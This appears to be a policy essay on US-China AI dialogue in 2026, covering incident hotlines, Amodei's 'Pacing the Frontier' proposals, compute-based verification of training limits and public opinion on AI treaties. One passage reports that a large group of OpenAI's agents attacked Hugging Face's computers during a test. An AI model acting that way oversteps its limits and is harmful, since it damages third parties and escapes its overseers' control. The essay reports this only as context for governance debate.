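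Before the next round, Yuyuan Tantian's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a post by an account linked to Chinese state television, listed what China hoped to discuss. The two sides would need to agree on a definition of "major risk", which incidents to report, how quickly, and what should happen to a government that failed to report one. Setting consequences for not reporting would make use of the telephone line closer to an obligation.

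The American aims for the dialogue were partly similar. In The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Bessent says the two governments would use the dialogue to share methods for testing models and set up direct alerts about serious incidents. A common testing method would begin a common standard, which would require more of both governments than a hotline does.

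Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen on 19 November that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to Bessent's account in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He also described the rule more narrowly, as covering "major" military operations. The agreement goes further than the Lima statement, which concerned only nuclear weapons, but Bessent mentioned no way to check it. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports a wider agreement on AI safety but doesn't explain what the guardrails are.

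It isn't clear whether the dialogue's November session took place. On 24 November, Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described it as planned for that month. The legal scholar Gilad Abiri, who wrote the article, wanted the talks to turn next to what developers must do before releasing a system. Trump and Xi expected to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

### What participants and observers blame

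Public attitudes to AI hardly feature in explanations of why these talks have achieved so little. In September, Trump said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). At the Shenzhen summit, he sounded more like the average Chinese respondent than the average American one. He called AI "almost completely good" but said its "bad elements" needed careful management, according to IANS's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026).

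Reports differ on what Trump opposed in that speech. IANS quotes him as rejecting "any form of robust regulation", while the Turkish version in Anadolu Agency's *Trump, Çin'deki APEC Zirvesi'nde yapay zekaya yönelik "küreselci düzenlemeye" karşı çıktı* has "globalist regulation". The difference matters because someone who opposes only global rules could still accept strict national ones. Xi, by contrast, called for AI to remain under human control, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

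Disputes over chips cause more friction than differences in public opinion do. Days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries. Huxiu reports that the American trade representative had kept export controls off the agenda in September. The US government had also just accused six Chinese companies of distillation, which means training a model on a rival model's answers. Chinese negotiators came anyway, so the two governments can apparently keep talks about accidents separate from their competition. This is easier when the talks don't threaten either side's competitive position.

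In Ng (2026), *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, the consultant George Chen says that farm trade is easier to advance than AI or chip controls, and that early successes could build trust. He adds that selling more farm goods would help Trump at home after his party's midterm losses. On this account, voters influence US-China relations through farm exports such as soybeans rather than through their attitudes to AI.

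The two governments also disagree about institutions. At a September press conference described in Sputnik's *中国外交部谈中美人工智能对话机制* (2026), a reporter suggested that the new mechanism was closer to the narrow American approach, centred on safety and alerts, than to China's broader one. The foreign ministry's spokesman replied that China wanted the United Nations to remain the main channel.

These accounts mention elite pressure and party politics, but no direct pressure from the public. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* describes weeks of calls for stricter rules from prominent people in technology and politics as background to the September deal. Analysts quoted in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) list Washington's changing politics, chip curbs and an unfinished tariff deal among the threats to good relations. Neither account mentions a difference between Chinese and American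 feelings about AI.

This silence is weaker evidence than it looks, since politicians seldom admit to refusing a good agreement because voters would have disliked it. A president who expects an angry reaction may also never propose a limit, which leaves no failed negotiation to explain.

### Proposals to slow the pace

In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed the open letter "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools that could "deliberately pace" automated AI development, in which AI does much of the work of building its successors. The signatories wanted governments to be able to slow development if necessary, but did not call for an immediate slowdown.

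Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, went further in September. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argued that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer because it was helping to build the next generation of AI. He was also alarmed by an incident in which a large group of OpenAI's agents attacked the computers of another company, Hugging Face, during a test. He proposed three steps:

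1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators the kind of access its own employees have.
2. Companies in democracies agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

The same essay argued that Washington should not sell China powerful chips or the machines that make them. *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that China's commerce ministry attacked the essay within days. A country has little reason to trust a rival's request for restraint when the same plan is meant to keep it behind, however its citizens feel about AI.

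*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published on 30 November, focused on American law. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, lists its five principles: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and pacing more generally. Amodei proposed a legally required wait of 60 to 90 days before a company may use a new frontier model to improve the next one. Parekh (2026), in *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*, reports that Anthropic itself adopted a 14-day wait and delayed part of the training of its next model by at least six weeks.

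How much this slows a company down depends on how long a generation takes. If a generation takes six months and nothing useful happens during the wait, a 14-day wait adds about 8% to that time and a 90-day wait adds about 50%. Suppose also that the American lead over China is three to six months, the range a Washington Times writer gave in June. A 90-day wait would then use up the lead within one or two generations, unless China slowed down too or export controls held it back.

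In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) of the AI Futures Project centers his criticism on the American lead. Amodei calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build the most powerful AI first. Lifland thinks making the risk very small requires many years of slower development, more than any American lead would allow. He would pause as soon as possible to show China that the United States was serious, then try hard to negotiate a joint slowdown. If China seemed determined to race anyway, he would resume development as slowly as possible without losing.

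The two men mainly disagree about how long it takes to make AI safe and what China's government would do in response. Polls of the Chinese public can't settle either question.

Other critics object to the argument coming from Amodei, or to the idea of a race. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) asks why an industry should police itself, and points out that Amodei's company was winning the commercial contest he wanted to slow. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) accepts that America can't simply stop while China continues, but thinks Amodei asserts the danger of a Chinese lead without demonstrating it. He asks how a small advantage in models would become military domination, and why anyone should assume that Americans would still control an AI powerful enough to provide it. Mowshowitz similarly complains that the second essay asserts, without demonstrating, that AI will turn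 out well if everyone does their job.

### Checking a limit on training

An agreement to slow down would need verification, because each side could gain by training a powerful model in secret. Most proposals begin with computing power. The amount that a training run uses is

operations = chips × operations per chip per second × share of capacity used × seconds

Reaching 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in California's law, takes about 32,000 chips running for 90 days, if each chip can perform 10¹⁵ operations a second and runs at 40% of capacity. If each chip needs 1.4 kilowatts including cooling, the site draws about 45 megawatts, enough for more than 30,000 American homes. Satellite images and electricity records can reveal a site that large.

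A stricter limit of 10²⁴ operations is much harder to check, because about 320 of these chips could reach it in 90 days and could fit in an ordinary building. A draft treaty that MIRI researchers published in November 2025 would ban training above that level, so it would require governments to find and monitor every group of more than 16 advanced chips. A group of 16 would need about five years to reach the limit.

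Inspectors would therefore have to count chips, starting at the few factories that can make the best ones. This is easier while production remains concentrated, but Bessent says China is building its own chip industry, though he thinks it is many years behind. Smuggled chips also wouldn't be on any official list. Export controls can make verification harder by giving China reasons to develop suppliers that foreigners can't monitor.

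Inspectors who know where the chips are still can't tell what they are being used for. In 2023 the researcher Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips occasionally record a fingerprint of the model they are training. The developer would later give inspectors a record of the training run, and the inspectors could repeat small parts of the run to check that it produces a model with that fingerprint.

They wouldn't need to examine every chip. If a fraction *f* of the declared chips took part in a forbidden run and inspectors checked *n* of them at random, the chance of catching at least one would be

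1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ

If 1% of chips are involved in cheating, checking 300 chips gives a 95% chance of detecting it. In the earlier game between two states, cheating was no longer worthwhile once the chance of detection reached one in three, which would require checking only 41 chips. These figures assume that governments have declared all their chips and that nobody can fake the fingerprints, but neither assumption is safe today.

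A limit would also need regular revision. If the computing power needed for a given ability halved every year, a model that once took 10²⁶ operations to train would take an eighth of that after three years. And an existing model can do dangerous things, or help design its successor, without a large new training run.

Amodei's embedded evaluators, whom he compares to the supervisors regulators sometimes place inside banks, would detect some violations that counting chips would miss. They could see whether a company had started using a new model before its waiting period ended. But an American evaluator in a Beijing laboratory, or a Chinese evaluator in one in San Francisco, could also learn trade secrets. Inspectors from other countries might be more acceptable, but both governments would still worry about leaks.

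Verification would matter even if the two publics agreed about AI, because governments that share a worry can still suspect each other. It also helps leaders defend a deal at home, because voters who distrust China don't have to take its word that it is complying.

### Would voters accept a deal with a rival?

The best-known experiment on this question dates from June 2018 and covers only Americans. Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe told 2,000 adults that an AI arms race was beginning between the United States and China. Some also read an argument for staying ahead, a warning about the dangers of a race, or an appeal to common humanity. Everyone then rated two policies. One was to invest more in military AI even if that made the race worse. The other was to cooperate with China, for instance on common safety standards, even if that meant giving up some American advantages.

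On average, people weakly agreed with both cooperation and more military investment. The correlation between the two answers was close to zero, and 29% of those who supported cooperation also supported more investment. People who had read about the dangers of a race favoured cooperation over investment, while the other groups supported the two about equally. A short warning therefore affected opinion, at least for a few minutes. But respondents didn't hear politicians argue against the warning or see the terms of an actual agreement.

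Competition can push opinion the other way. Michael Horowitz found in a 2016 experiment that Americans were more supportive of developing autonomous weapons if they read that other countries or armed groups were developing them. In practice, voters would hear about the danger of AI and the rival's progress at the same time, and these two results don't tell us which would affect their opinion more.

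Public support for an agreement may also depend on which president proposes it. In experiments, Michaela Mattes and Jessica Weeks (2019) found that Americans are more willing to accept a conciliatory policy from a hawkish president than from a dovish one. By that reasoning, a president who talks constantly about beating China could win support for an AI agreement more easily than one with a record of worrying about AI. Experiments in which Chinese and American respondents are asked about the same AI treaty are hard to find, so nobody can yet say how the two publics' attitudes would combine.

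### How attitudes could still matter

The strongest argument that the attitude gap matters concerns agreements that governments haven't yet tried to make, such as a cap on training. A cap would require large sacrifices from both the United States and China. American senators would have to defend it to voters who distrust China and like the idea of leading in AI, although most of those voters want AI controlled. Chinese leaders would have to explain why the country was holding back a technology they have promoted as a source of growth. The range of agreements that each side could get accepted at home could therefore be narrow, and leaders who know this may propose only small steps.

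Public worry could also widen the range of international agreements with enough domestic support for the United States to accept, if it rises at the right moment. Mok (2026) describes in *What the Past Tumultuous Week in AI Safety is All About* how an Anthropic researcher, Jacob Coxon, resigned in September and accused the leading companies of gambling with people's lives. His announcement had 172 million views, and the Washington summit took place about two weeks later. However, the two governments had already agreed in May to talk, and Mok thinks the debate had as much to do with competition with China and political deadlock in Washington as with safety.

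So far, there is more evidence against the idea that differing attitudes have shaped the talks than for it. American and Chinese attitudes stayed far apart while cooperation between the two governments stopped, resumed and expanded. The American public is more worried about AI than the Chinese public, yet the US government has been more hostile to global rules. Even if both countries had the same attitudes, chip controls, the wish to lead in AI and the difficulty of checking promises would remain obstacles.

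Public attitudes are most likely to affect binding limits on training, particularly if the limits involve foreign inspectors and need approval from the US Senate. They are less likely to affect common standards, although accepting a rival's safety tests could cause an argument. They are least likely to affect an incident channel, since it takes nothing away from either public, but the channel could still become controversial if people learned that their government had warned a rival about a dangerous AI system before warning them.
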